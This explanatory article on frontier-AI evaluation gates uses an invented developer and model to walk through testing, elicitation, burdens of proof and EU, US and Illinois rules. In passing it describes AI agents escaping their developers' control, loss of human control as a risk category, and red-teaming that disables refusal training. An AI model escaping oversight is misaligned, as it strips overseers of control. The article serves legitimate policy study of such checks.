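# Evaluation gates for AI: accountability, evidence and the risk of gaming

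## What an evaluation gate is

An evaluation gate is a rule that requires testing an AI model, and then acting on the result or reporting it, before making a decision about the model, usually whether to release it to customers. Some gates are laws, and others are promises that AI companies have published about their own conduct. Nearly all concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, which lawmakers often define by the computing power used to train them. People who want gates worry that the abilities that make such a model useful to a chemist or a programmer would also help someone make a nerve agent or attack a power grid, and that a model might escape its developer's control.

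Older industries have long had gates. A drug company, for example, has to run clinical trials before a regulator lets it sell a new drug. Convergence Analysis (2024), a research group that surveyed AI regulation in the United States, China and Europe, explained that it is much less obvious what to test in an AI model than in a drug, because people with different aims and skills can get very different things out of the same model.

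### The five pieces

An evaluation gate consists of a trigger, a test, an evidence duty, a decision rule and a consequence. An invented example can show how they fit together. Alder, a developer that earns $2 billion a year, wants to release a model called Heron in Illinois in the spring of 2028. The example is set in Illinois because the state's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, has some version of each part. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, a briefing from the law firm Skadden (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), the last of the Act's duties takes effect on 1 January 2028, so Alder would face all of them.

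The trigger determines which models the gate covers and when it applies. Illinois covers general-purpose models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Under the engrossed bill (the text before final passage) of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, that total includes any later training the developer adds. Suppose Alder used 0.8 × 10²⁶ operations for Heron's original training run and another 0.3 × 10²⁶ to teach it to operate a computer. The total of 1.1 × 10²⁶ puts Heron over the threshold. Alder's annual revenue also exceeds $500 million, the level at which the heavier duties start. Alder must publish a report on Heron before or when it makes the model available to others. Sending Heron to outside researchers for testing does not count as release.

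Computing power is a rough measure of danger. The AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, also uses it to help choose which models to examine, but acknowledges in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that this could miss risky ones. The institute adds that a model can become more dangerous after release, for instance when its developer connects it to web search. Illinois deals with this by asking for a new report on any "substantially modified" version. But Alder decides whether a modification is substantial using a process set out in its own published rules, so the developer has a good deal of control over when the gate applies again.

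A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, such as help with a cyberattack. A safeguard evaluation measures whether the protections around the model stop misuse or unwanted actions. Alder's testers then begin with capability, giving Heron 40 hacking exercises that each require it to find a string of text hidden in a computer system. With a plain instruction, Heron solves 8. The testers spend the next two weeks writing better instructions, supplying software tools and switching off the training that makes Heron refuse suspicious requests, since a refusal would look like an inability. After these changes, Heron solves 22.

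That extra work is elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out a model's full ability. It raised Heron's score from 20% to 55% without changing what Heron could do. A determined criminal might get to 70%. The AI Security Institute, which uses all of these methods, wrote that it had a long way to go before it could claim to bring out a model's full ability. Elicitation can also make the result too high if testers tune their tools on the same exercises they later score, so careful testers use separate exercises for tuning and scoring.

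For the safeguard evaluation, Alder restores Heron's protections and has specialists try 500 times to get forbidden help from it. They succeed 15 times, so the safeguards stop 97% of the attempts.

Alder could do all this with its own staff or use a third-party evaluator, meaning a tester or auditor that is not part of the developer, even if the developer pays it. Outsiders can check a company's claims and examine risks the company would rather not examine. The AI Security Institute estimates that a light, automated round of tests takes one to two weeks, including the write-up, and that a full round, with expert attackers and sometimes a study of how much the model helps human volunteers, takes several weeks. Illinois does not require Alder to use outside testers, but Alder's report must state how far any took part. The Act does require a yearly audit by an outside auditor, who mainly checks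 whether Alder obeyed the Act and so could give it a clean report in a year when Heron was dangerous.

The evidence duty is the obligation to produce, keep or hand over proof about a model's risks. Alder's report on Heron must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results. Under the Act, "catastrophic" broadly means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Alder must keep the full audit report while Heron is in use and for five years afterwards. It may black out trade secrets and security details in what it publishes. The engrossed bill prohibits Alder from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

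To determine whether Alder can release Heron, the gate also needs a decision rule. The core of the rule is a threshold, the test result that triggers a requirement for more protection, a delay or a refusal. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes a well-made rule as a pair of "if-then" thresholds: if the model's measured danger reaches one level, its measured protection must reach another. Alder's rule might be that if a model solves more than half of the hacking exercises, Alder will not release it until the safeguards stop 99% of attacks. Heron scored 55% and its safeguards stopped 97%, so Alder would have to wait. If the testers had used only the plain instruction, Heron would have scored 20% and the 99% requirement would not have applied.

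Alder chose those numbers itself, not an Illinois official. The Act requires Alder to write a safety framework (a developer's own published rules on which risks it tests for and how it responds to the results), describe its thresholds there, and comply with it. Alder may change the framework as long as it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days, so it could raise its threshold from 50% to 60% the week before release.

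Finally, a gate should have a consequence both for a developer whose model fails and for one that never tested. If Alder releases Heron in violation of its own framework, the state attorney general can sue for up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Alder faces the same penalties if it skips the tests, because the report has to summarise those tests. A $1 million penalty is 0.05% of Alder's annual revenue. The Act has no approval step at which an official could reject Heron because of its score. The closest equivalent in the engrossed bill is a rule that a large developer may not operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee.

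### Three strengths of gate

The Illinois law imposes a duty to test and report. Alder makes the decision about Heron, but it must follow its own published rules, and it leaves a record that prosecutors and the public can use against it.

A veto is stronger because it lets a public authority stop a model's release or use, as drug regulators can with a medicine. Alder would send its 55% and 97% figures to an agency and wait for a decision. A veto needs a better test than a reporting duty does, since the agency has to be able to defend either decision, and the AI Security Institute considers the science too young for testers to certify that a system is safe. None of the three American states with frontier AI laws has given itself a veto over releases. The European Union comes closer. A developer doesn't need a permit to release a general-purpose model there, but since 2 August 2026 the European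 Commission has been able to demand access to a model and order corrective measures, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

The weakest gate is a voluntary promise. On 29 September 2026, six companies signed an accord at the White House, promising to monitor their models, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and have a board committee oversee all of this. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it carries no penalties and no federal agency supervises it (National Law Review, *Trump’s AI Accord*). In December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month, but *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

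Company safety frameworks began as promises of this kind, and their wording tends to give the companies discretion. METR, a non-profit that designs AI evaluations, compared twelve of them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine included capability thresholds and nine had conditions for halting a release, but only seven committed the company to eliciting a model's full ability. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The best got 34% and the median was 18%. These scores measure what the companies wrote, which may be better or worse than what they do. Most of the frameworks used phrases like "may consider" even for major steps such as pausing development. If Alder's framework had been written that way, Heron's 97% would not have obliged Alder to act.

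A developer's promise can become a legal duty. California, New York and Illinois all require large developers to publish a safety framework, and once a statute orders a company to follow its own framework, departing from it is illegal. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes how New York copied its framework requirements from California's law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) treats the three states' laws together as a de facto national standard, on the grounds that developers will offer their models in those states as well as everywhere else. That is plausible, although as of December 2026 only California's law is in force.

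| Gate | Who tests | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | The developer; the Commission can also evaluate | Corrective orders; fines up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| California | The developer | Published framework and release report; fines up to $1 million per violation |
| New York (from 1 January 2027) | The developer | Published framework and release report; serious incidents reported within 72 hours |
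| Illinois (from 1 January 2027, framework and audit from 2028) | The developer, with a yearly outside audit of compliance | Published reports; fines up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| US federal voluntary scheme | Federal agencies, if the developer offers access | No licence or clearance needed for release |
| China (as of 2024) | The developer, by a security self-assessment | Entry in a state registry of algorithms |
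| Company safety frameworks | The developer, sometimes with outsiders | More safeguards, a delay or a halt, as the company's own rules provide |

China's gate is the hardest to classify. Developers of public-facing services have to pass a self-assessment, but Convergence Analysis could not find out what it contained.

### Where gates came from

Most of these arrangements date from 2023. The White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023) records the commitments that leading AI companies made to the Biden administration in July of that year. The companies agreed that models more powerful than any then on the market would undergo internal and external red-teaming, in which people try to provoke dangerous behaviour. They meant the commitments to last until regulation on the same issues replaced them.

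That September Anthropic published the first scaling policy, following an idea that METR had introduced earlier in the year. It is called a scaling policy because it allows a company to keep scaling up its models only as long as its protections keep pace with their abilities. Companies had already agreed to look for danger under the July commitments, and the scaling policy added a rule for what to do if they found it.

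President Biden's executive order of October 2023 directed the Secretary of Commerce to require developers of the most powerful models to share their red-teaming results with the government. According to Convergence Analysis, these included results on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and a model's ability to copy itself. The order did not specify any result that would stop a release. President Trump rescinded it in January 2025.

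The company policies lasted longer. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later. By December 2025, METR had counted twelve published frameworks, and lawmakers in California and Brussels had begun to write rules around them.

Heron's file might protect the public by leading Alder to fix the safeguards before a criminal finds the gaps. It might also protect Alder, which could use the file in court after an attack to show that it had tested its model and published what the law required. Supporters and critics of evaluation gates disagree about whom the gates protect and under what conditions.

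## The case for mandatory tests: accountability and evidence

Supporters of mandatory testing point out that an AI company knows far more about its models than anyone else. Alder's staff know what data they trained Heron on, how it behaved before they taught it to refuse suspicious requests, and which tests went badly. Customers and officials see only the finished product and whatever Alder chooses to publish. Alder can find out more easily than anyone else whether Heron is dangerous, but it also has the most to lose from finding out.

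Without a duty to test, a company may be better off not knowing what its model can do. If Alder never checks whether Heron can break into computer systems, its managers can truthfully say after an attack that they did not know it could. If Alder does check, and Heron solves 22 of the 40 hacking exercises, a victim's lawyer could cite that result in court. Alder's own lawyer, if cautious, might therefore advise against running the test. A duty to test removes this advantage because skipping the test becomes a violation itself. But Alder could meet a bare duty to test by stopping at Heron's first score of 8, which would teach it very little, so the duty also has to cover how hard the testers try.

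A written result also helps trace responsibility to particular people. Suppose the head of testing sends the 55% score to the head of product on 3 March 2028, and Alder releases Heron on 20 March with safeguards that still stop only 97% of attacks. An investigator with both documents can ask the head of product what he did in those 17 days, rather than having to work out what a company of several thousand people "knew".

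Lying also becomes easier to punish. A court would struggle to call "Heron is safe" false because the claim is so vague, but Alder's own files would prove that "Heron solved 8 of 40 exercises at full effort" is false. A developer that gives the European Commission misleading answers to a formal request now risks a fine, according to the legal news site Mondaq (2026).

Supporters want the record kept long after the release because the science of testing is still new. Somebody may discover in 2031 that the 40 exercises missed a whole class of attack. Reviewers could then use the original files to check whether every competent tester missed it in 2028, which could clear Alder, or whether Alder's own staff had pointed it out, which could show that Alder was at fault.

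Finally, mandatory tests prevent companies from gaining a lead by skipping them. If Alder spends four weeks on tests and its rival Birch spends none, Birch reaches customers first, unless the law requires both to test. Company promises seem to weaken when nobody enforces them. Reviewers cited in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. Stelling and colleagues noticed that several company frameworks measure risk relative to what competitors do, which would let the whole industry lower its standards together. Competition would explain both findings, though neither proves it was the cause.

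This part of the argument is weaker than the rest because the same rule burdens some developers more than others. A four-week delay may be a nuisance to a company with $50 billion in revenue but a disaster for one that is running out of money. A developer outside the law's reach faces no delay.

Few experts object to the tests themselves. Convergence Analysis cites a 2023 survey in which 98% of respondents agreed that leading AI labs should carry out a package of measures including pre-release risk assessments, dangerous-capability tests and outside audits. The question was about what labs should do, however, and people who agree on that may still disagree about whether the law should require it.

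### Producing, disclosing and persuading

"Requiring evidence" can mean imposing any of three duties. A duty to produce evidence makes Alder run tests that it might otherwise skip. A duty to disclose makes Alder hand over the results it has. A duty to persuade makes Alder convince somebody, such as a regulator, that Heron is safe enough before it can release the model.

Each duty is insufficient alone. If Alder only had to disclose, it could run no tests and have no results to disclose. If it only had to produce evidence, it could run all 40 exercises, keep the results secret and release Heron immediately. If it only had to persuade, it could choose the evidence that made Heron look best.

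*Research and the Approval Process* (2019), by the economists Emeric Henry and Marco Ottaviani, describes how American drug law acquired these duties over more than half a century. A 1906 law introduced federal penalties for adulterating or misbranding medicines but did not require manufacturers to test them. In 1938, after a drug containing a toxic solvent killed about 106 people, Congress made companies submit safety data to the Food and Drug Administration before selling a drug. The agency gradually gained the power to ask for more data if the first submission did not satisfy it. Amendments in 1962, after the thalidomide disaster, strengthened the agency's control over experimental drugs and led to the modern system, in which the agency sets the standard of proof before the research begins.

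The American state laws on frontier AI contain duties to produce and disclose, but no duty to persuade.

### Who loses when the evidence is weak

A duty to persuade needs a burden of proof, the rule that determines which side loses when the evidence is insufficient. Suppose that experience with similar models suggests that 70% of them are safe, and that the law allows release only when a regulator is 95% confident that a model is safe. Before any testing, the odds that Heron is safe are 70 to 30, or about 2.3 to 1. The regulator needs odds of 95 to 5, or 19 to 1. Under Bayes' rule, the odds after seeing the evidence equal the odds before, multiplied by how many times as likely that evidence is from a safe model as from a dangerous one. Raising the odds from 2.3 to 19 therefore takes evidence that is about 8.1 times as likely to come from a safe model.

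To meet this demanding requirement, a test that passes 90% of safe models would have to pass no more than about 11% of dangerous ones. Suppose the best available test passes 30% of dangerous models. A safe model is then only three times as likely to pass as a dangerous one, so a pass raises the regulator's confidence that Heron is safe from 70% to 87.5%. If Alder bears the burden of proof, it cannot release Heron even though Heron passed.

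If the burden of proof is instead on the regulator, it must be 95% confident that Heron is dangerous before it can stop it. If Heron fails the same test, the chance that it is dangerous rises from 30% to 75%, because dangerous models fail 70% of the time and safe ones 10% of the time. That is alarming but still below 95%, so Alder may go ahead.

With a test this weak, whichever of Alder and the regulator has the burden of proof will lose, whatever the result. Supporters of mandatory tests would therefore put the burden on the developer, to give it a reason to pay for a better test. Passing a second test as good as the first would be enough if the two tests' errors were independent. A safe model would then be nine times as likely as a dangerous one to pass both, and two passes would raise confidence that the model is safe to about 95.5%. If both tests used similar hacking exercises, the second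 pass would raise confidence much less.

The calculation also shows why a duty to persuade needs full disclosure. Suppose Alder has a test that passes 90% of safe models and 11% of dangerous ones, which is just good enough. It runs three independent versions and reports only the best result. Nearly every safe model would pass at least one version, but so would about 30% of dangerous models. The reported pass is therefore only 3.4 times as likely to come from a safe model as from a dangerous one, instead of eight times. A regulator who doesn't know about the other versions would be 95% confident that the model is safe, when she should be 89% confident.

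How strong the evidence must be depends heavily on the 70% starting point. If it were 90%, the evidence would only have to be about twice as likely from a safe model as from an unsafe one, and at 50% it would have to be 19 times as likely. Drug regulators can use decades of past applications to choose a figure. Nobody has a comparable record for frontier models, so two honest experts could disagree about Heron mainly because they started from different numbers.

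### How the standard of proof changes the research

Henry and Ottaviani show why a higher standard of proof does not always produce more evidence when the applicant pays for the research and can give up. In their mathematical model, a product is either good or bad, and an applicant pays for research that gradually reveals which. The applicant earns the same amount from approval in both cases, while the regulator gains from approving a good product and loses from approving a bad one. Both see every result as it arrives, and each result raises or lowers their shared confidence that the product is good.

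The regulator approves a model once confidence in its safety reaches an upper threshold. The applicant gives up if confidence falls to a lower threshold, because further research would probably be a waste of money. The regulator would be indifferent between approving and rejecting when the expected gain equals the expected loss. If approving a dangerous AI model would do 19 times as much harm as approving a safe one would do good, the point of indifference is 95% confidence that the model is safe.

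The applicant chooses the lower level based on the upper one. When approval requires more evidence, success costs more to reach, so the applicant abandons the research sooner. The table shows the model's results for a hypothetical company that starts at 70% confidence and, because of its testing costs, would give up at 50% if the standard were 95%. For simplicity, the model assumes that delay costs nothing.

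| Confidence needed for approval | Confidence at which the company gives up | Safe models released, per 100 models | Dangerous models released | Safe models abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 38% | 55 | 6 | 15 |
| 95% | 50% | 42 | 2 | 28 |
| 99% | 77% | 0 | 0 | 70 |

With a 99% standard, the company would give up at 77% or below. It starts at 70%, so it would never begin. Raising the standard from 95% to 99% would keep out the last 2 dangerous models, but it would also keep out 42 safe ones and prevent all of the research. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm the 2 dangerous models would do.

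Henry and Ottaviani compare three ways of organising the approval decision. In the first, the applicant makes a single take-it-or-leave-it request, and the regulator approves it if approval looks at least as good as rejection. In the second, the regulator can keep asking for more evidence. Because it values the evidence and doesn't pay for it, it asks for a lot, and applicants who foresee this give up early. In the third, the regulator commits to a standard before the research starts. Its best choice is then a somewhat lower standard than it would otherwise set, because this encourages applicants to do more research. Both sides are better off than when the regulator can keep asking for more. This is a good argument for thresholds that developers know in advance.

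The paper's case for strict approval is weaker when research is expensive. If research is free and delay harmless, a committed regulator makes no mistakes. But once research costs enough, society does better with the take-it-or-leave-it request, because a stronger regulator ignores the applicant's research costs and discourages too much research. AI tests take weeks, while clinical trials often take years, which makes the committed regulator look more attractive for AI. But even a few weeks' delay can hurt a company in a race with other AI companies, and nobody has estimated the quantities in the paper's model for AI.

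The applicant in this model never has to do research. Whenever research is costly, the applicant stops too early from society's point of view under all three arrangements. Requiring a minimum set of tests could push it past that point, but the paper does not study such a requirement, and forcing a company to test a hopeless product would waste money. The model also assumes that the applicant cannot hide bad results. Its conclusions would still hold if results were private but verifiable, as long as the regulator could see how long the research had lasted. For Heron, that would mean telling the regulator how many tests Alder had run as well as how the best one went.

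### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires a great deal of evidence but no prior permission. Its heaviest duties for general-purpose models apply to models with "systemic risk", currently those trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. According to CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, Article 55 of the Act requires developers of these models to evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and tampering.

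Those duties are vague, and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI, gives the detail. Signing is voluntary. A company that signs and follows the Code gets a simpler way to show that it obeys the Act, while one that refuses must show this by other means. The Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta said it would not sign.

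If Alder signed the Code and wanted to sell Heron in Europe, it would first have to decide what level of risk it would accept. The Code requires it to consider four dangers every time: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; large-scale manipulation of people; and loss of human control over the model. Alder would define measurable levels for each, including at least one that Heron has not reached, and leave a safety margin for errors such as weak elicitation. CSET points out that Alder would choose the acceptable level itself, but argues that writing the level down beforehand makes it harder to change when a release is at stake.

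Alder would then test Heron. The European Commission's Code requires testers to put in at least as much elicitation effort as the criminals they are worried about could manage, so the first score of 8 out of 40 would not be acceptable. Testers get access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, information about its training data and past results, enough computing power to repeat their tests, and enough time, which the Code suggests is at least 20 business days for most risks and methods.

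Independent outside evaluators also have to test Heron, with the same kind of access, unless one of two exceptions applies. Alder may skip them if Heron is no riskier than a model that has already been through the process, or if it looked early for qualified evaluators, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and failed to appoint any. A company that did not want outside evaluators could make little effort to find them, but it would still have to account for the added uncertainty in its release decision and explain in writing why it went without them.

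The results go into what the Code calls a Model Report, which must contain every evaluation result that matters for understanding the risks and explain how the testers elicited the model's abilities and scored its answers. For each relevant evaluation, Alder supplies at least five randomly chosen samples of Heron's inputs and outputs, and the Commission's AI Office can ask for more. Random selection prevents Alder from picking only samples in which Heron behaved well. Alder must also justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, describe how it decided to release Heron, and identify foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold.

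That last item makes the report useful after release. If Alder writes that Heron is acceptable because it cannot browse the web, and later decides to connect it to the web, Alder must update the report before making the change available. With some exceptions, Alder must also send a new version at least every six months while Heron is among its most capable models on the market. It must keep detailed technical records for ten years after the launch.

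Alder still decides whether to release Heron. The Code allows it to proceed only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable, but it does not need the AI Office's agreement first. Alder must send the office the report, with its evidence and reasons, by the day Heron goes on sale. If officials consider Alder to be acting in good faith, it can send an interim version by then and the rest up to 15 business days later, so the office can receive the full evidence three weeks after customers receive the model.

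The public gets much less, because Alder has to publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks", and it can remove sensitive commercial information. CSET regrets that this leaves outside researchers with little to examine.

A separate part of the Act comes closer to an ordinary gate. It requires developers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring or in medical devices, to go through a conformity assessment before selling them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The duties on general-purpose models with systemic risk already apply, and Mondaq reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information about them on 29 August 2026.

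### What companies provide without compulsion

If companies already supplied good evidence voluntarily, there would be little need for any of this. Two groups have graded what they do supply.

Stelling and colleagues scored companies' safety frameworks and found a median of 18%. Anthropic scored highest and the Canadian company Cohere lowest, at 8%. They published the passage and reasoning behind every score on every criterion, so a company that disagrees can show where it thinks the score is wrong. They also calculated that a company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. At least one company had already adopted each of those practices on paper, so it is hard to argue that they are impossible.

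The gap was widest in governance, meaning who decides and who checks them. A company that adopted the best practices of its peers would score 75% on governance, while the median score was 20%. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. If a framework sets no such limit, an investigator cannot show that the company exceeded it. Stelling and colleagues concluded that the frameworks work better as tools for companies to improve their own practice than as a way for outsiders to hold them to account.

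The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, looks beyond the frameworks to what companies do. According to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, seven researchers and governance experts graded nine companies in six categories, including risk assessment and information sharing, using public data and what the companies told them. No company got an A in any category.

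Anthropic came first overall in the 2026 AI Safety Index with 2.66 points, a C+, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). OpenAI led in risk assessment because it ran a wider range of tests and worked with a variety of outside testers. Three companies failed. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives xAI's score as 0.65 and DeepSeek's as 0.47, and the French company Mistral scored lower than both.

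Mistral and xAI are awkward cases for supporters of the European approach, since Mistral signed the whole Code of Practice and xAI signed its safety chapter. They may have signed and done little, or they may have done more than the graders could see. Neither company answered the institute's survey, NDTV reports, and the Code lets a company send its full report to the AI Office while publishing only a summary or nothing. Mistral said the index did not suit its approach to developing models. The grades came out in July 2026, a month before the Commission could enforce the Act against these companies.

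The index therefore can't show whether the Code works, but it does illustrate the supporters' point about voluntary evidence. Alibaba and DeepSeek didn't answer the survey either, which brings the total to four of the nine companies, and an outsider can't tell a careless company from a secretive one.

### What a record must contain

A lot of paperwork does not hold companies accountable. As critics point out, a company can fill in every form, release a dangerous model and face no consequences. Suppose Alder's report on Heron read: "Internal and external experts rigorously evaluated Heron, and Alder judged its risks acceptable." An official could not tell from that sentence which version of Heron the experts evaluated, what would have counted as unacceptable, or whom to question.

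A useful record would include the exact version of the model and whether its safeguards were on. It would list both hacking scores, 8 out of 40 and 22 out of 40, and what the testers did in the two weeks between them. It would include the date Alder set its 50% threshold, so that readers could see if Alder had raised it to 60% the week before release. It would also show that the safeguards stopped 485 of 500 attacks, when Alder's own rule required 495. It would include the name of the person who approved the release, that person's reasons, and any objections from the staff who ran the tests.

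Different people could act on different parts of this. The attorney general of Illinois could compare 485 with 495 and sue Alder for breaking its own framework. An outside tester with access to the model could repeat the exercises and report a different score. Alder's board could ask the person who approved the release why 485 was good enough, and replace him if the answer was bad. After an attack, a court could check whether the attacker had used a weakness that Alder had already recorded.

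The European Commission's Code covers most of this list. It also says how a company can make sure there is someone to question. An executive responsible for work such as research or product development answers for the risks, and another senior person, who does not run that work, monitors how well the company manages them. Signatories must keep track of their key risk management decisions in case the AI Office asks for evidence.

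To use even an excellent record, officials need the skill to notice that a 20% score came from a low-effort test, the time to read a long technical report while the developer prepares its next model, and the power to act on what they find. If the AI Office received Heron's record on the day of the launch and saw the 485, it could open an investigation, but Heron would already be on sale.

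## The case for a power to block release

An official would benefit from reading Heron's file before the launch only if she could stop the launch. Otherwise, Alder could ignore her comments and release Heron anyway. Supporters of a veto therefore hold that a test matters only if someone can block a release because of its results.

The maker of Elixir Sulfanilamide, the poisonous medicine that led to the 1938 drug law, checked its flavour, appearance and smell before shipping 633 crates, according to *Certified Safe* (2024), a report that proposes a licensing scheme for frontier AI. The first toxicity test came a month later, after doctors in Oklahoma had reported deaths. The company had chosen tests to find out whether the medicine would sell, and no official had the authority to require a different one.

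### How a veto changes the tests

Carpenter and Ezell's *An FDA for AI?* (2024) uses the term "approval regulation" for how the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medicines. The agency makes a company test a drug, then uses the results to decide whether the company, which bears the burden of proof, may sell it.

In their account, the veto improves the tests. The FDA needs particular results to make its decision, which lets it dictate how companies run their trials. A company that would have been satisfied with a small trial runs a bigger one, because the agency is harder to convince. New drugs also earn more than old ones, so a company that misbehaves over one application puts its most valuable future products at risk. That incentive could be stronger still in AI, where a developer may have a new model to submit every few months.

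The FDA can ask for more studies after it approves a drug, but by then the company is already selling it. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the agency approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled 26 of their 85 commitments to do follow-up studies, or 31%. Some of the rest may have needed more time, but companies would be unlikely to leave so many studies unfinished if they had to complete them before selling the drugs.

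Under the 1938 drug law, the FDA had 60 days to refuse a drug as unsafe, and it could not check whether the drug worked. That power was enough for Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the agency, to turn down thalidomide, which later proved to cause birth defects. The 1962 amendments gave the agency 180 days and made companies prove, through clinical trials in people with the disease, that a new drug was effective as well as safe.

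Congress had help in creating those trials. Pharmacologists, statisticians and cancer researchers were working out how to run them in the same decades, and Carpenter and Ezell think the regulator depended heavily on their work. A law that demanded equally good evidence about Heron now would require tests that nobody yet knows how to run.

### Frontier AI against the conditions for a veto

According to Carpenter and Ezell, approval regulation works for medicines because the product is well defined, scientists can measure its risks, outsiders can observe its development, and officials can enforce bans. They then ask how far frontier AI has the same features.

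An AI product is harder to define than a drug. The FDA approves a molecule, and every patient gets the same one, so a side effect in one hospital is a warning to doctors in another. Suppose a regulator approves Heron in March. In May Alder connects it to the web. In June one customer trains it further on private data, and another builds software that lets it work unsupervised for days. If each of these changes needs a new approval, the regulator will receive more applications than it can review, but if none does, the approval will soon describe a model that nobody uses. A model can also be dangerous before release, because a thief could copy it and use it, whereas a failed drug can sit harmlessly on a shelf.

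Measuring the risk may be harder still. Doctors know that many drugs strain the liver and how to detect the damage, and they can count cases among thousands of patients. There is no comparable sample of AI catastrophes, and there may be possible harms that nobody has thought of. Carpenter and Ezell compare red-teaming to the pre-2008 stress tests of American financial institutions, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. They think perhaps the greatest obstacle to an FDA for AI is that AI tests fit poorly with an approach that relies on large samples and well-defined risks.

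Since they wrote that in 2024, AI agents have escaped their developers' control in several security incidents, as CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* notes. Regulators now have some real events to study, but they can learn little from them about how likely an incident with 50 deaths is.

AI development is easier to hide than drug development. A drug company has to register a new drug before testing it on people in the United States, hospitals and outside statisticians help with the trials, and insurers generally won't pay for an unapproved product. Alder, by contrast, could train Heron and use it internally for months before an outsider noticed. More supervision could fix much of this. A large training run needs a large data centre, and the data centre's owner could report it. Governments do sometimes pay to watch an industry closely. American agencies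 employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022.

A ban is enforceable as long as only a few rich companies can build frontier models and all of them are subject to the same governments. Cheaper training would weaken the first condition, and foreign developers already weaken the second. Published models are also harder to recall than drugs. In 1937 the FDA sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists and recovered the 234 gallons of the elixir that people had not yet used. If Alder published Heron's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, no inspector could recover the copies. Supporters of licensing can fairly cite this as a reason to act before release.

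Weaker standards abroad may be less of a problem than they seem. European countries approved drugs on weaker evidence than the United States for a long time, but Carpenter and Ezell point out that Europe moved towards the American standard rather than the reverse, and many observers now consider Europe the stricter of the two.

On this evidence, frontier AI does not yet meet the conditions. The missing measurements matter most, because better inspection would not help an official who did not know which result should worry her. Carpenter and Ezell reach a similar view but expect that lighter rules, such as reporting duties, could teach regulators what they need to know. Drug regulation took most of a century to develop that way. Carpenter and Ezell also acknowledge that waiting is dangerous, because the worst accidents might leave no chance to learn from them.

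### A licence to train and a licence to release

*Certified Safe* is more optimistic and describes a complete licensing process, modelled on how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new types of aircraft. The process would cover any model whose planned training exceeds a high threshold of computing power.

Alder would need its first permission before training Heron. It would describe the model, give a timetable, forecast how Heron's abilities would grow, and show that it had put agreed safety and security measures in place. During the training, which the regulator would monitor, Alder and the regulator would list the requirements for release, and Alder would plan an experiment to test each one. After the training, Alder would run the experiments and the regulator would check the results. If Heron met every requirement, the regulator would issue a document setting the conditions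 for Heron's legal use and the safety measures Alder had to keep up afterwards.

Suppose attackers had to get past Heron's safeguards in fewer than 1% of attempts, and Alder planned 500 attempts. Alder's own rule would allow 5 successes, since that is exactly 1%. A regulator who put the burden of proof on Alder would be stricter, because a model with a true rate of 1% could easily show a lower rate by chance. To keep the chance of passing such a model below 5%, she could allow only 1 success. If instead she had to prove that Heron broke the limit, with the same 5% allowance for error, she would need at least 10 successes. Any result from 2 to 9 would therefore pass or fail depending on who had the burden of proof. With 15 successful attacks, Heron would fail in both cases.

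The scheme deals with two of Carpenter and Ezell's conditions fairly well. Because it starts before training, the regulator would know that Heron existed and could check its protection against theft. The scheme does less about measurement. *Certified Safe* lists among its major challenges writing requirements that are specific and complete, and designing experiments that reliably show whether a model meets them. The other challenges are companies that secretly use uncertified models, a computing threshold that may cover the wrong models, and harm to American innovation. The paper's most urgent recommendations include better tests and work on defining "ready to release", so although it supports licensing, it does not claim that a regulator could start next year.

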